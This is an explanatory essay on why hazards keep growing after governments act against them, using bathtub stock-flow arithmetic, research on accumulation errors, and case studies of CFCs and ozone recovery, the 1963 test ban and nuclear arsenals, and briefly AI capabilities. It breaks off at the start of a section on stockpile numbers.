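# How hazards keep growing after action begins: CFCs, nuclear arsenals and AI capabilities

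## Why a hazard can grow after action against it has begun

Many hazards keep growing for years after governments begin to act against them, for both physical and political reasons. A measure that was strong enough when governments chose it may therefore be too weak by the time it takes effect. Ozone depletion, nuclear weapons and artificial intelligence are three quite different cases.

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are industrial gases that manufacturers once put into refrigerators, spray cans and foam. High in the atmosphere they release chlorine, which destroys the ozone that shields living things from ultraviolet light. Governments agreed in the 1987 Montreal Protocol to cut CFC production. In *世界气象组织：全球臭氧层恢复持续见效*, a report for the Chinese news agency Xinhua, Wang (2026) writes that the ozone layer began to recover only around 2000 and that Celeste Saulo, head of the World Meteorological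 Organization, expects full recovery to take decades more.

In August 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. The treaty did not limit the number of weapons, and the world's stock of warheads kept rising until the mid-1980s.

The European Commission proposed the European Union's AI Act in April 2021. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, while legislators were still negotiating the text. The Act entered into force in August 2024, and its obligations apply in stages over the following years. AI models became more capable throughout this period. Unlike the hazards from CFCs and nuclear arsenals, this one has not yet begun to shrink, so nobody can say how long after the first action that will happen.

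### Hazard, harm and response lag

A hazard is something that can cause damage, such as chlorine in the stratosphere, a nuclear arsenal or a dangerous AI capability, and harm is the damage it actually does. Harm can come decades after the hazard appears, or never. Chlorine does its damage continuously, but an arsenal can go forty years without being used in war and then do all its harm within hours. So a hazard can grow without having hurt more people so far, and a decade without harm is poor evidence that it is shrinking.

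A stock is the amount of something present at a given moment, and flows add to it or subtract from it over time. Cronin, Gonzalez and Sterman (2008), in *Why don't well-educated adults understand accumulation?*, give the example of water in a tub, where the stock is measured in litres and the flows in litres per second. CFCs in the air are a stock, and a year's emissions are a flow.

The response lag is the time from the decision to act until the hazard stops growing. It has three parts. The first is the time between the general decision to do something and the adoption of a particular measure. The second is the time it takes to bring the measure into force, including ratification, transition periods and setting up a body to check compliance. The third is the time the hazard keeps growing after the measure is in force.

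Governments committed in principle to protecting the ozone layer in March 1985. They adopted the Montreal Protocol two and a half years later, and it entered into force in January 1989. The ozone layer began to recover about eleven years after that, so diplomacy took less than four of the roughly fifteen years. This division is rough, because the treaty phased in its cuts and the ozone layer's recovery only approximately marks when chlorine levels began to fall.

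Short-term variation can also hide the fact that a hazard has begun to shrink. Wang reports that the Antarctic ozone hole of 2025 was the fourth or fifth smallest since 1992. In 2026 the weather caused a greater loss of ozone. Anyone looking only at those two years would have concluded that the recovery had reversed, but NOAA (2026), the US ocean and atmosphere agency, still judged the long-term recovery to be on track.

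### A bathtub with numbers

Suppose a tub holds 100 litres. The tap adds 20 litres a minute and the drain removes 10, so the level rises by 10 litres a minute. In symbols, with *S* for the stock, *I* for the inflow and *O* for the outflow:

dS/dt = I − O

Now somebody turns the tap down by a quarter, to 15 litres a minute. The level keeps rising, because 5 litres a minute more flows in than out. Cutting the flow by half, to 10 litres a minute, would hold the level steady, and only a deeper cut would lower it.

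Real measures usually take effect in steps. If the person closes the tap steadily, cutting the inflow by 1 litre a minute every minute, it will be shut after twenty minutes.

| Minute | Inflow (litres/min) | Outflow (litres/min) | Net flow (litres/min) | Level (litres) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 10 | +10 | 100 |
| 5 | 15 | 10 | +5 | 137.5 |
| 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 150 |
| 15 | 5 | 10 | −5 | 137.5 |
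| 20 | 0 | 10 | −10 | 100 |

For the first ten minutes, the level keeps rising even though the inflow is falling. It peaks when inflow equals outflow, and returns to its starting point only when the tap is fully closed. If the person waits two minutes before starting to close the tap, the tub already holds 120 litres by then, and the level peaks at 170 litres instead of 150.

Whether this does harm depends on the height of the rim. If the rim is at 180 litres, no water spills in either version. If it is at 140, water spills after about five and a half minutes, when the inflow has already fallen by more than a quarter. With no action, it would have spilled after four minutes. Cutting the inflow by a quarter immediately, with no further cuts, would have delayed the spill until minute eight but not prevented it.

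The example assumes a drain that always runs at the same speed. Many real stocks drain faster the fuller they are, which changes the shape of the curve, but in both cases the stock grows as long as inflow exceeds outflow.

### How people misjudge accumulation

The reasoning requires only addition and subtraction, but many well-educated people get it wrong. In 2000 Linda Booth Sweeney and John Sterman, a system dynamics researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), showed graduate students at an elite university a picture of a bathtub with graphs of the water running in and out, and asked them to sketch the water level over time. Cronin and colleagues report that fewer than half drew it correctly.

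In a later experiment on climate, Sterman and Booth Sweeney (2007), in *Understanding Public Complacency About Climate Change*, gave 212 MIT graduate students a plain description of how carbon dioxide builds up in the air, including the fact that emissions were about twice natural removal. Three-fifths of the students had degrees in science, technology, engineering or mathematics. They were shown a scenario in which the concentration rises a little further and levels off by 2100, and asked to draw the emissions and removal that would produce it. For the concentration to level off, emissions must equal removal. But 84% of the students drew lines that broke the rules of accumulation, and nearly two-thirds drew emissions staying permanently above removal.

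People struggle with the same reasoning even when the subject is less complicated and politically loaded than climate. Cronin and colleagues gave 173 graduate students, all of whom had taken calculus, a graph of the people entering and leaving a department store each minute for half an hour. 96% found the minute when most people entered, and 95% found the minute when most people left. But only 44% could say when the store was fullest, which is the minute when the two lines cross, and 31% could say when it was emptiest. The most common mistake was to pick the minute when arrivals exceeded departures by the widest margin, which is when the store is filling fastest. Simpler graphs, familiar settings and better incentives did not eliminate these errors.

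People assume that a stock moves in the same pattern as its flows, a habit that Cronin and colleagues call the correlation heuristic. They also point out that the heuristic gives the right answer when the net inflow grows exponentially, because the stock then grows exponentially too. This seems to me the most important point for policy.

 

People who watch a hazard grow in this way see years of evidence for a rule that fails as soon as someone cuts the inflow. They may conclude that a cut has failed because the level is still rising, or put off acting because they expect the level to drop promptly after a cut.

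These results may be less bleak than they look, because most people apparently know how inflow and outflow determine whether an amount rises, but fail to notice that this applies to the problem. In *Knowing how and knowing when*, Sterner, Adawi and colleagues (2019) gave a similar climate task to 214 people on an open online course about sustainability, and only 21% solved it. They then asked some of them directly how inflow and outflow must relate for the amount to stop rising. Of those asked about carbon dioxide, 54% answered correctly, and of those asked about a bathtub, 70% did.

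The evidence that this error leads to complacency is also weaker than the evidence that people make it. Sterman and Booth Sweeney suggest that weak support for cutting emissions may come more from misunderstanding the dynamics than from uncertainty or indifference to the future. Yet 93% of the participants Sterner and colleagues asked wanted strong action immediately, although few had solved the task. These participants had signed up for a sustainability course, so they were hardly typical, and they disagreed too little for the researchers to test whether solving the task correlated with support for action. The study does show that people can favour early action without getting the arithmetic right.

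Teaching helps people avoid these errors. Choudhary, Rao and Dutt (2023), in *Does correlation heuristic dependence reduce due to classroom teaching?*, compared 45 students at an Indian technology institute who had taken a five-month system dynamics course with 45 who had not, and the trained group made fewer errors. A short explanation seems to help much less, since reading about the bathtub analogy produced no significant improvement among Sterner's participants.

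### Four mechanisms

The plain bathtub covers only one of the ways in which a hazard outgrows the action against it.

One reason is that a hazard can accumulate and remain after its source stops. CFCs stay in the air for decades, so closing a factory does nothing about the gas already sold. Earlier cuts would have helped, and so would a faster way to remove the gas, had one existed.

A hazard can also grow because a measure does not cover all of its sources. The 1963 test ban is the clearest example. Nuclear arsenals grew for twenty years afterward, and slow implementation cannot explain this, because the treaty entered into force within about two months of signature. It allowed underground testing and placed no limit on warhead production or arsenal size, so more time would not have made it reduce arsenals. Closing such a gap requires wider coverage.

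A hazard can also become more dangerous while legislators draft, negotiate and phase in the rules. AI is the leading example, because its capabilities can change a great deal within one legislative cycle. A rule written for one generation of models may first apply to a much stronger one.

Finally, a hazard can spread to new holders. China, which had not signed the test ban, exploded its first nuclear device in October 1964, fourteen months after the treaty was signed. AI can spread at far lower cost. Once a developer publishes an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, run and modify, the developer cannot recall the copies. The number of holders can then rise even if the best model stops improving.

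The bathtub analogy fits some of these mechanisms better than others. CFCs obey conservation of mass regardless of what anyone decides. Warheads can also be counted as they enter and leave a stockpile, but governments control both flows and could in principle have reversed them at any time. Cronin and colleagues count knowledge among the things that accumulate, which is reasonable up to a point, but copying a file or a method leaves the original in place, and nothing removes knowledge in the way that sunlight breaks down CFC molecules.

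"Hazard momentum" is a convenient label for growth after action has begun, but it has no measured value, because nothing in these cases corresponds to the mass and velocity that define momentum in physics. The label also doesn't explain the growth. Saying that arsenals grew because of momentum leaves out the governments that ordered the warheads. Each hazard needs its own unit: for ozone, the concentration of chlorine in the stratosphere; for arsenals, the number of warheads or their explosive power, which can change differently; and for AI, perhaps the length of task a model can complete or the number of people who hold a model of a given strength. These units can't be converted into one another, so it makes no sense to ask which hazard had the most momentum. Time is the only scale the hazards share, and it allows a narrower comparison of their effective lead times, meaning the time each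 takes to reach a dangerous level minus the response lag.

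## How CFCs went on damaging the ozone layer after production was cut

Chlorine from CFCs is the best understood of the three hazards because scientists can measure the gases in the air and know what destroys them. Most of the delay between the production cuts and their effect came from how slowly the gases break down. The rest came from political choices about which gases to control and how quickly.

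### From the factory to the ozone layer

A CFC molecule can spend decades in a refrigerator's cooling circuit or in the bubbles of an insulating foam before it escapes. Almost nothing near the ground can then destroy it. It barely dissolves in rain, doesn't react with the compounds that remove most pollutants from the lower atmosphere, and can't be broken apart by the sunlight that reaches the surface. Manufacturers liked CFCs because this inertness made them much safer in a kitchen than the toxic or flammable refrigerants they replaced. Winds mix the gas around the globe within a year or two, and rising air in the tropics lifts some of it into the stratosphere, the layer between roughly 10 and 50 kilometres up that holds most of the ozone.

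There the ultraviolet light is strong enough to knock a chlorine atom off the molecule. The atom then takes part in a cycle of two reactions:

Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

A chlorine atom destroys an ozone molecule in one reaction, and a second reaction frees the atom to destroy another. One atom can repeat this cycle thousands of times before it forms a more stable compound such as hydrogen chloride, which eventually drifts down and washes out in the rain. Bromine from halons, a family of fire-extinguishing gases, also destroys ozone and does far more damage per atom than chlorine.

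The process goes much further over Antarctica. In winter, a ring of wind called the polar vortex encloses the air above the continent, and this air becomes so cold that clouds form in the stratosphere. The stable chlorine compounds turn back into reactive ones on the cloud particles. When the sun returns in spring, these reactive compounds destroy most of the ozone at those heights within weeks. The size of the ozone hole therefore depends on the weather as well as the amount of chlorine.

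CFCs take decades to disappear from the atmosphere, even after emissions stop, because only a small share of the world's air rises high enough each year for ultraviolet light to break up the CFCs in it.

### How deep a cut had to be

Let *S* be the amount of a CFC in the air, *E* the yearly emissions and τ (the Greek letter tau) the lifetime of the gas, which is the average time a molecule lasts before something destroys it. The stock then changes according to

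dS/dt = E − S/τ

Emissions add to the amount of a CFC in the atmosphere, while the amount lost each year grows with the amount present. *The return to 1980 stratospheric halogen levels* (Lickley, Daniel and colleagues, 2024) describes how the international ozone assessments calculate this balance one year at a time. The paper defines a gas's lifetime as the total amount in the atmosphere divided by the amount lost each year.

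If emissions stop completely, the amount of a CFC left in the air after t years is S(t) = S₀e^(−t/τ), where S₀ is the amount at the start and τ is the gas's atmospheric lifetime. Current estimates of the lifetime are about 52 years for CFC-11, which manufacturers used mainly to blow foam, and about 102 years for CFC-12, the common refrigerant. After 30 years without any emissions, 56% of the CFC-11 and 75% of the CFC-12 would still be in the air. After a century, 15% and 38% would be left.

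A complete stop is the best possible case. To find the smallest cut that stops the stock from growing, suppose emissions have grown for a long time at a steady rate *g*. The stock then grows at the same rate, so dS/dt = gS. Putting this into the balance gives

gS = E − S/τ, and therefore S/τ = E/(1 + gτ)

The left side of the second equation is the yearly removal. It equals only a fraction 1/(1 + gτ) of yearly emissions, and the stock stops growing only when emissions fall to that level. The necessary cut is therefore

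1 − 1/(1 + gτ) = gτ/(1 + gτ)

With growth of 5% a year and a lifetime of 100 years, gτ is 5, and the cut needed to hold the level steady is five-sixths, or 83%. The cut is this large because most of a fast-growing, long-lived gas was emitted recently, so little of it has been removed and removal lags far behind emissions. If people had emitted the gas at a constant rate for several centuries, removal would have caught up with emissions and no cut would be needed.

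The same equation gives the effect of weaker measures. The table starts from 5% growth and shows the stock 30 years after an immediate change in emissions, as a multiple of its size on the day of the change.

| Emissions from day one | CFC-11 after 30 years | CFC-12 after 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| Keep growing at 5% a year | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Frozen | 2.1 | 2.3 |
| Halved | 1.35 | 1.5 |
| Cut by 72% (CFC-11) or 84% (CFC-12) | 1.0 | 1.0 |
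| Stopped | 0.56 | 0.75 |

Under a freeze, the amount of CFC-12 would still more than double within a generation. If the freeze continued indefinitely, the amount would rise to about six times its starting level.

Real emissions never grew this smoothly, but the formula comes close to the estimates that scientists made at the time from the actual record. In its first report, in 1990, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that assesses climate research, calculated that holding concentrations at their then-current level would require cutting emissions of CFC-11 by 70–75% and of CFC-12 by 75–85%.

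These figures are for emissions, but the treaty limits production and consumption. Gas already inside equipment keeps leaking, so emissions fall more slowly than production, and a cut in production has to be deeper or earlier to have the same effect as a cut in emissions.

### From the first warning to the chlorine peak

The chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland published the warning in June 1974, in *Stratospheric sink for chlorofluoromethanes*. They found no process in the lower atmosphere that would remove CFCs. They estimated that the gases would last 40 to 150 years, a range that includes both of today's values, and that concentrations could reach 10 to 30 times their level at the time. Accumulation was therefore part of the argument from the beginning, eleven years before anyone reported an ozone hole.

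The United States, Canada, Sweden and Norway banned most CFC spray cans in the late 1970s. World CFC production levelled off for some years, then rose again as more was used for refrigeration, foam and cleaning electronics. In May 1985 Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey reported that ozone over their station had dropped steeply every spring. Nobody had predicted a loss that large, because scientists' models left out the chemistry on cloud particles.

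The Montreal Protocol of September 1987 required industrial countries to freeze their consumption of the main CFCs at the 1986 level, then cut it by 20% from 1993 and by 50% from 1998. Developing countries got ten more years. By the arithmetic above, the treaty as first signed could not have stopped chlorine from accumulating, because a 50% cut was well short of 72%, let alone 84%, and would come only after eleven more years of emissions.

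The treaty did, however, require regular scientific reviews and include a procedure for tightening the cuts. In London in 1990, governments agreed to end CFC production in industrial countries by 2000 and added carbon tetrachloride and methyl chloroform, two chlorinated chemicals the original text had left out. In Copenhagen in 1992, they brought the CFC deadline for industrial countries forward to 1996. Developing countries had until 2010 to end production.

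Total chlorine near the ground peaked in about 1993 or 1994, sooner than the lifetimes of the CFCs would suggest. The main reason was that the concentration of methyl chloroform, which lasts only about five years in the air, dropped quickly once factories stopped using it as a solvent. CFC-11 peaked at around the same time as total chlorine, but CFC-12 didn't peak until about 2003. Once the methyl chloroform had gone, its decline could no longer reduce total chlorine.

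### One measure for chlorine and bromine

The amount of chlorine near the ground is an imperfect guide to the hazard. The gases carry different numbers of chlorine and bromine atoms, they break up at different heights, and they take years to reach the place where they do damage. Scientists combine all this in equivalent effective stratospheric chlorine, or EESC. Lickley and colleagues give the general form:

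EESC = a × (Σ nfρ for chlorine + α × Σ nfρ for bromine)

For each gas, *n* is the number of chlorine or bromine atoms in a molecule, and *f* is the share of the gas that has broken up by the time the air reaches the region in question, relative to the share of CFC-11 that has broken up, which is *a*. The concentration the gas would have there if none of it had broken up is ρ, which depends on how much of the gas the air contained when it entered the stratosphere. The sums run over all the gases, 16 in the recent assessments.

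Bromine is given the weight α because it destroys ozone more efficiently than chlorine. The usual value of α is 60 in the middle latitudes and 65 near the poles. Halon-1301 has one bromine atom per molecule and CFC-11 has three chlorine atoms, so if both break up at the same rate, one molecule of halon-1301 counts as much as 20 molecules of CFC-11 in the middle latitudes. Even a gas that is very rare in the air can therefore affect the recovery date.

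The 2006 and 2010 assessments assumed that gas levels in the stratosphere follow those at the surface with a delay of three years. Later assessments account for the mixture of recent and much older air in the stratosphere. The formula used since 2022 gives still more weight to the older air, because the gases in it have had longer to break up. By this formula, the stratosphere responds to a cut at the surface more slowly than scientists had supposed.

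Ozone-depleting gases in the stratosphere over Antarctica peaked around 2000. By 2025, they had fallen about a third of the way back to their level before the ozone hole, according to the World Meteorological Organization's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*.

### The ozone hole since the peak

WMO (2026) measures the severity of an ozone hole by the mass of ozone missing. In 2025, a mild year, the shortfall peaked at 36.7 million tonnes, more than a quarter below the 1990–2010 average of 50.1 million.

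The 2026 ozone hole was the seventh largest in 48 years of monitoring. NOAA reports that it averaged 9.6 million square miles during peak season, more than twice the size of the United States. The large-scale weather systems that usually disturb the polar vortex were especially weak in August and September, so a bigger area was cold enough for ozone destruction. Paul Newman, who has long led NASA's ozone research team, estimated that the hole would have been 1 to 2 million square miles larger in the same weather with the chlorine levels of 2000. His estimate is a better measure of the treaty's effect than the ranking because it holds the weather constant.

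Wang, Solomon and colleagues (2025) separated the two influences more rigorously in *Fingerprinting the recovery of Antarctic ozone*, using a method from climate research. They used models to work out the pattern of recovery, by month and altitude, that declining chlorine should produce, then looked for it in satellite measurements. The pattern appears in the data from 2005 onwards, and natural variation is very unlikely to have produced it. This statistical evidence that the ozone hole had begun to heal came 38 years after governments signed the treaty.

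If current policies continue, WMO expects ozone to return to its 1980 level by about 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 in the rest of the world. These dates come from the 2022 edition of the international ozone assessment, which appears every four years, and the next edition may change them again. Its executive summary is already out, and according to NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026) the core report will follow at the end of 2026.

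The return to 1980 is a convention. Some ozone loss had already happened by then, as Lickley and colleagues note, so a stratosphere that reaches the benchmark still contains a good deal of chlorine from CFCs. The ozone dates and the chlorine dates also differ. EESC in the middle latitudes returns to its 1980 level only in about 2066, a generation after the ozone there. Carbon dioxide cools the upper stratosphere, which slows the reactions that destroy ozone, and ozone can recover while chlorine is still above the benchmark. (That the year 2066 also applies to Antarctic ozone is a coincidence.)

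### Gas that still escapes

The Ozone Secretariat, which administers the treaty for the United Nations, counts 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances as phased out. The amount of chlorine entering the atmosphere has fallen by less, because some of it comes from old products, production that broke the rules and uses the treaty exempts.

The old products are the bank: gas that factories have already made and sold but that has not yet escaped. In the model that Lickley and colleagues describe, a fixed share *r* of the bank *B* leaks each year, and a share *d* of the year's production *P* escapes at once:

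E = rB + dP

The rest of the new production goes into the bank. Suppose a ban brings *P* to zero when the bank holds a million tonnes, and 3% of it leaks each year. The bank then emits 30,000 tonnes in the first year. Thirty years later it still holds about 400,000 tonnes and leaks 12,000 tonnes a year. Recovering the gas and destroying it can reduce these later emissions, which a ban on production can't do. The Ozone Secretariat reports that the treaty's members approved another technology for destroying concentrated CFCs, a steam plasma arc, at their meeting in Kigali in November 2026. Recovering the gas is usually harder than destroying it. It is fairly easy to remove from a refrigerator, but the foam in a wall has to come out with the wall.

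Nobody knows exactly how big the banks are. One method subtracts all the CFCs ever emitted from all those ever produced, so the estimate is a small difference between two large numbers. If producers made 10 million tonnes and 9 million escaped, the bank is 1 million tonnes, and a 5% error in the emissions figure would change it by 450,000 tonnes, or nearly half. The other method, which is no easier, counts the refrigerators, buildings and other things that contain CFCs and estimates how much is in each. Research since 2020 has revised the estimates upwards.

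Evidence of illicit production emerged in 2018. Stephen Montzka of NOAA and colleagues showed in *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11* that the concentration of CFC-11 had declined only about half as fast since 2012 as in the decade before. Emissions had evidently risen by about 13,000 tonnes a year, while countries were reporting almost no production. Possible explanations for the slower decline included new production, faster leakage from the bank and a change in stratospheric winds. Later studies, as Lickley and colleagues recount, traced emissions to eastern Asia and concluded that they probably came from new production in breach of the treaty. Matthew Rigby and colleagues (2019), in *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations*, attributed about half or more of the global rise to eastern China. By 2019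 global emissions had dropped back.

The episode can count for or against the treaty. An independent measuring network detected the violation, and the emissions stopped soon after publication, but by then they had gone on for about five years. Some of the new gas also went into foam, so part of it is now in the bank and will leak for decades. Rigby's team could locate the source because South Korea and Japan had stations downwind, but large parts of the world have no such station. In Kigali the members discussed new stations, particularly in the Global South, but could not agree on the arrangements for host countries. They also failed to agree on stronger measures against illegal trade.

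The treaty's limits exclude feedstocks, which are ozone-depleting chemicals that factories turn into other substances, such as newer refrigerants or plastics. Negotiators exempted them because the process consumes the chemical. According to *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer* (Reimann, Western and colleagues, 2026), the exemption rested on two assumptions: that only 0.5% of the amount produced would escape, and that production would decline. But the *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2022) described feedstock use and emissions as rapidly expanding. For every million tonnes of feedstock, a leak of 0.5% releases 5,000 tonnes. A leak of 3% would release 30,000 tonnes, more than twice the rise in CFC-11 emissions that caused alarm in 2018.

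Tonnage overstates the growth in the hazard, however, because much of the additional feedstock is HCFC-22, which destroys far less ozone per tonne than a CFC. Weighted by their power to destroy ozone, the amounts countries reported for 2022 were still below those for 1993.

According to the 2022 assessment, eliminating feedstock emissions would bring the chlorine recovery in the middle latitudes forward by almost four years, largely because it would cut emissions of carbon tetrachloride. *Repair delayed* (2026), an article in the Indian environmental magazine Down To Earth, puts the possible delay to ozone recovery at up to a decade, but that figure includes the effect of space debris burning up in the atmosphere as well as feedstocks.

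### Why the recovery date kept moving

The 2006 ozone assessment projected that equivalent effective stratospheric chlorine (EESC) in the middle latitudes would return to its 1980 level in 2049, 43 years later. By 2022 the projected date was 2066, 44 years away. Recovery appeared no closer than it had sixteen years earlier, although chlorine had been falling throughout.

To find out why, Lickley and colleagues recalculated all five assessments with the same EESC formula, which reduced the slip from 17 years to 12.6. They then changed the other assumptions one by one. The first and last rows of the table were calculated by subtraction from their figures.

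| Cause | Years added to the recovery date |
|---|---|
| New formula for EESC | 4.4 |
| Different methods of calculating banks | about 4 |
| Revised atmospheric lifetimes | about 3.5 |
| Underestimated emissions of carbon tetrachloride | about 3 |
| Corrected estimates of past concentrations | about 1 |
| Other causes | about 1 |

CFC-11, CFC-12, halon-1301 and carbon tetrachloride account for about 90% of the 12.6 years. Some of the other twelve gases moved the date later and others earlier, so their effects largely cancelled out.

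Scientists used to put the lifetime of CFC-11 at 45 years and now put it at 52. This raises the share of the gas that would remain 50 years after emissions end from 33% to 38%. Projected chlorine levels are therefore higher for every future year, and even a modest correction like this can shift the expected date of the ozone layer's recovery by years.

About nine of the 17 years come from the formula, the lifetimes and the past concentrations. Scientists had been too optimistic about these; the atmosphere itself had not got worse in these respects, and no government could have prevented this part of the slip. The other large items, about seven years in all, come from emissions that people can still reduce by emptying the banks or stopping the leaks of carbon tetrachloride. Lickley and colleagues make the same distinction, identifying banks and feedstocks as open to future controls.

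None of the delay in the projected recovery date came from a weakening of the treaty. The last amendment with much effect on equivalent effective stratospheric chlorine (EESC) dates from 2007, and it tightened the rules. The errors mostly made the wait look shorter than it was, which is a concern for anyone planning a response to a slow hazard. A government that relied on the date projected in 2006 would have underestimated the remaining wait by more than a quarter, even though the projection used the best science available.

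### Skin cancers after the peak

The harm from ozone loss peaks much later than the loss itself. A thinner ozone layer lets through more ultraviolet light, which damages the DNA in skin cells. The risk of the common skin cancers depends largely on a person's lifetime dose of this light. Someone who was a child in 2000, when the ozone layer was at its thinnest, will reach the usual age for these cancers around 2060.

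Harry Slaper and colleagues estimated this delay in *Estimates of ozone depletion and skin cancer incidence to examine the Vienna Convention achievements* (1996). They modelled how emissions affect chlorine, ozone, ultraviolet exposure and eventually skin cancer under three sets of rules. Without any restrictions, skin cancer incidence would have quadrupled by 2100. Under the Montreal Protocol as signed in 1987, it would have doubled, and in both cases it would still have been rising. Under the Copenhagen amendments of 1992, ozone would reach its minimum around 2000, but the excess in skin cancer would peak about 60 years later, at almost 10% of the rate without ozone depletion.

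The middle scenario is the most instructive because it measures the inadequacy of a 50 percent cut in cases of disease. In the third, where the policy succeeds, most of the remaining harm still falls on people who were young or not yet born when governments adopted it. Skin cancer statistics from the 1990s therefore could not have shown whether the treaty was working.

Later studies used better models of the atmosphere and reached similar conclusions. In *Skin cancer risks avoided by the Montreal Protocol* (2013), Arjan van Dijk and colleagues estimated that by 2030 the treaty will be preventing about two million cases of skin cancer a year worldwide, or 14% of the number that would otherwise occur. Sasha Madronich and colleagues (2021) studied only the United States but looked further ahead. They calculated that the treaty would prevent 443 million cases of skin cancer and 2.3 million deaths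 among people born between 1890 and 2100. Their total is much larger because it covers whole lifetimes, extending far into a future in which unregulated depletion would have become extreme.

All of these results come from models. No one can check them by counting patients, because skin cancer rates also depend on holidays, clothing, sunscreen, skin colour and how long people live, and these have changed more since the 1970s than ultraviolet levels have in most inhabited places. Doctors also can't tell which tumours are due to CFCs. The absolute numbers are therefore much less certain than the timing, which follows from the slow removal of chlorine and the decades between exposure and disease.

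### What a later start would have cost

The mass balance gives a simple rule for the price of delay. Suppose emissions grow at rate *g* until the day they stop completely. Waiting one more year makes the stock larger by a factor of e^g, and the air needs gτ additional years to remove the excess. Together with the year of waiting itself, this moves the return to any given level by

1 + gτ years

With growth of 5% a year, each year of delay postpones recovery by 3.6 years for CFC-11 and 6.1 years for CFC-12. For CFC-12, a ten-year delay would therefore have postponed recovery by about six decades, and even with growth of 3%, each year of delay adds about four years. The rule assumes an overnight stop and ignores the bank, so it describes the size of the effect but can't predict a recovery date.

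In *The ozone layer: the road not taken* (1996), Michael Prather and colleagues, including Rowland, modelled the effects of a later start. They assumed that the 1974 warning had never come and that CFC use had kept growing as before. Ozone depletion would then have been much more severe by the 1990s and would have lasted far longer, even with a prompt response to the discovery of the hole. The spray-can bans of the 1970s, though much weaker than the later treaty, interrupted the growth in CFC use when each further year of it would have added substantially to the damage.

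Martyn Chipperfield and colleagues estimated in *Quantifying the ozone and ultraviolet benefits already achieved by the Montreal Protocol* (2015) that without the treaty, the Antarctic ozone hole would have been about 40% larger by 2013, and a deep hole would have opened over the Arctic in the cold spring of 2011.

*What would have happened to the ozone layer if chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) had not been regulated?* (Newman et al., 2009) describes the best-known simulation of a world without limits on ozone-depleting substances. Production of these substances grows by 3% a year, and the world loses 17% of its 1980 ozone by 2020 and 67% by 2065. Ozone in the lower stratosphere over the tropics holds steady until about 2053, then falls almost to zero within five years. By then, changes in circulation have cooled the air there enough for the reactions on cloud particles that destroy ozone over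 the Antarctic to begin near the equator. In the middle latitudes of the northern hemisphere, the summer sun's power to burn skin more than doubles by 2060.

Governments would very likely have responded to this within eighty years, so the end of the simulation is better read as a limit than as a forecast. But a late response would have lowered CFC levels only slowly. If governments had waited until 2040 and then stopped all emissions at once, three-quarters of the CFC-12 in the air that year would still have been there in 2070. The stock in 2040 would also have been several times the size of the one the real treaty had to deal with.

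The treaty succeeded despite the long response lag. Chlorine stopped increasing far below the levels at which the models show a collapse. The 1987 text alone would not have achieved this, since Slaper's projection shows skin cancer rates under it doubling by 2100 and still rising. Governments strengthened the treaty twice in the following five years, before the stratosphere had shown any sign of improvement.

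## Why nuclear arsenals grew after the 1963 test ban

The world's nuclear arsenals kept growing until 1986 because governments ordered new warheads faster than they retired old ones. Unlike CFCs, which sunlight eventually breaks down whatever governments do, a warhead stays in an arsenal until somebody removes it. The 1963 test ban allowed this growth because it dealt with a different hazard, radioactive fallout, which it reduced within a few years.

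### What the treaty banned and what it allowed

The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty bans nuclear tests everywhere except underground. Underground tests remain legal as long as they don't spread radioactive debris beyond the testing country's borders, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Limited Test Ban Treaty*. The treaty doesn't limit the production of plutonium or warheads, or the bombers, missiles and submarines that carry the warheads.

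Negotiators had sought a complete ban for years. Their main obstacle was that a small underground explosion looks much like an earthquake on a seismograph, so the United States wanted inspectors to visit suspicious sites. By 1963 it was asking for seven visits a year, but the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, would accept at most three. According to the National Academies' *Nuclear Test Bans*, some participants thought five was the obvious compromise, but neither Khrushchev nor President Kennedy felt secure enough at home to propose it.

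Part of the American worry came from a mistake. Burr and Montford (2003), in *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963*, write that US Air Force analysts studied data from underground tests in 1958 and concluded that small Soviet earthquakes were far more common than experts had thought. That implied many more false alarms and inspections. The analysts had overestimated the number, but their work was so secret that no one found the error for several years.

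According to the JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*, leaving underground tests out of the treaty removed the need for inspectors. The negotiators in Moscow then finished in under two weeks. Both sides kept their weapons programmes. According to *The Containment of Underground Nuclear Explosions*, a 1989 report by the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, Kennedy knew that American weapons development could continue underground, and the Soviets had reached the same conclusion about their own.

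### The Joint Chiefs' conditions

The treaty needed a two-thirds majority in the US Senate and would probably have failed if the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's most senior military officers, had opposed it. In April 1963 they had argued that the United States could keep its lead in nuclear technology only by testing in every environment.

By August the Joint Chiefs of Staff were willing to support the limited ban, on conditions. Their *JCS Statement on the Three-Environment Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*, a secret paper written a week after the signing, sets out four safeguards: "comprehensive, aggressive, and continuing" underground testing, weapons laboratories modern enough to attract and keep good scientists, readiness to resume atmospheric tests promptly, and better detection of violations. The chiefs' most serious reservation was that the treaty might cause "euphoria in the West" and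 weaken the will to spend on defence.

Kennedy's administration formally agreed to all four safeguards, and the Senate approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19. To win the ban, the president had promised to vigorously carry out the tests it still allowed. Without that promise, the treaty might well have failed in the Senate, so it is hard to say that the safeguards made things worse. But they did ensure that the treaty would not slow weapons development much.

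Nuclear testing increased after the 1963 ban. The Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Testing Tally* lists 600 tests by all countries up to the end of 1963 and 1,456 afterwards. The United States carried out 347 tests in the first period and 683 in the second, and the Soviet Union carried out 221 and 494. The second period was longer, but the yearly averages also rose, from 18 to 24 for the United States and from 15 to 18 for the Soviet Union, counting from each country's first test to its last.

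A pause of almost three years, in which neither superpower tested, lowers these averages for the years before the treaty. The averages also don't show the rush of testing that followed the pause. There were 178 tests worldwide in 1962, while the highest count after the treaty was 79, in 1968.

### The stockpile in numbers

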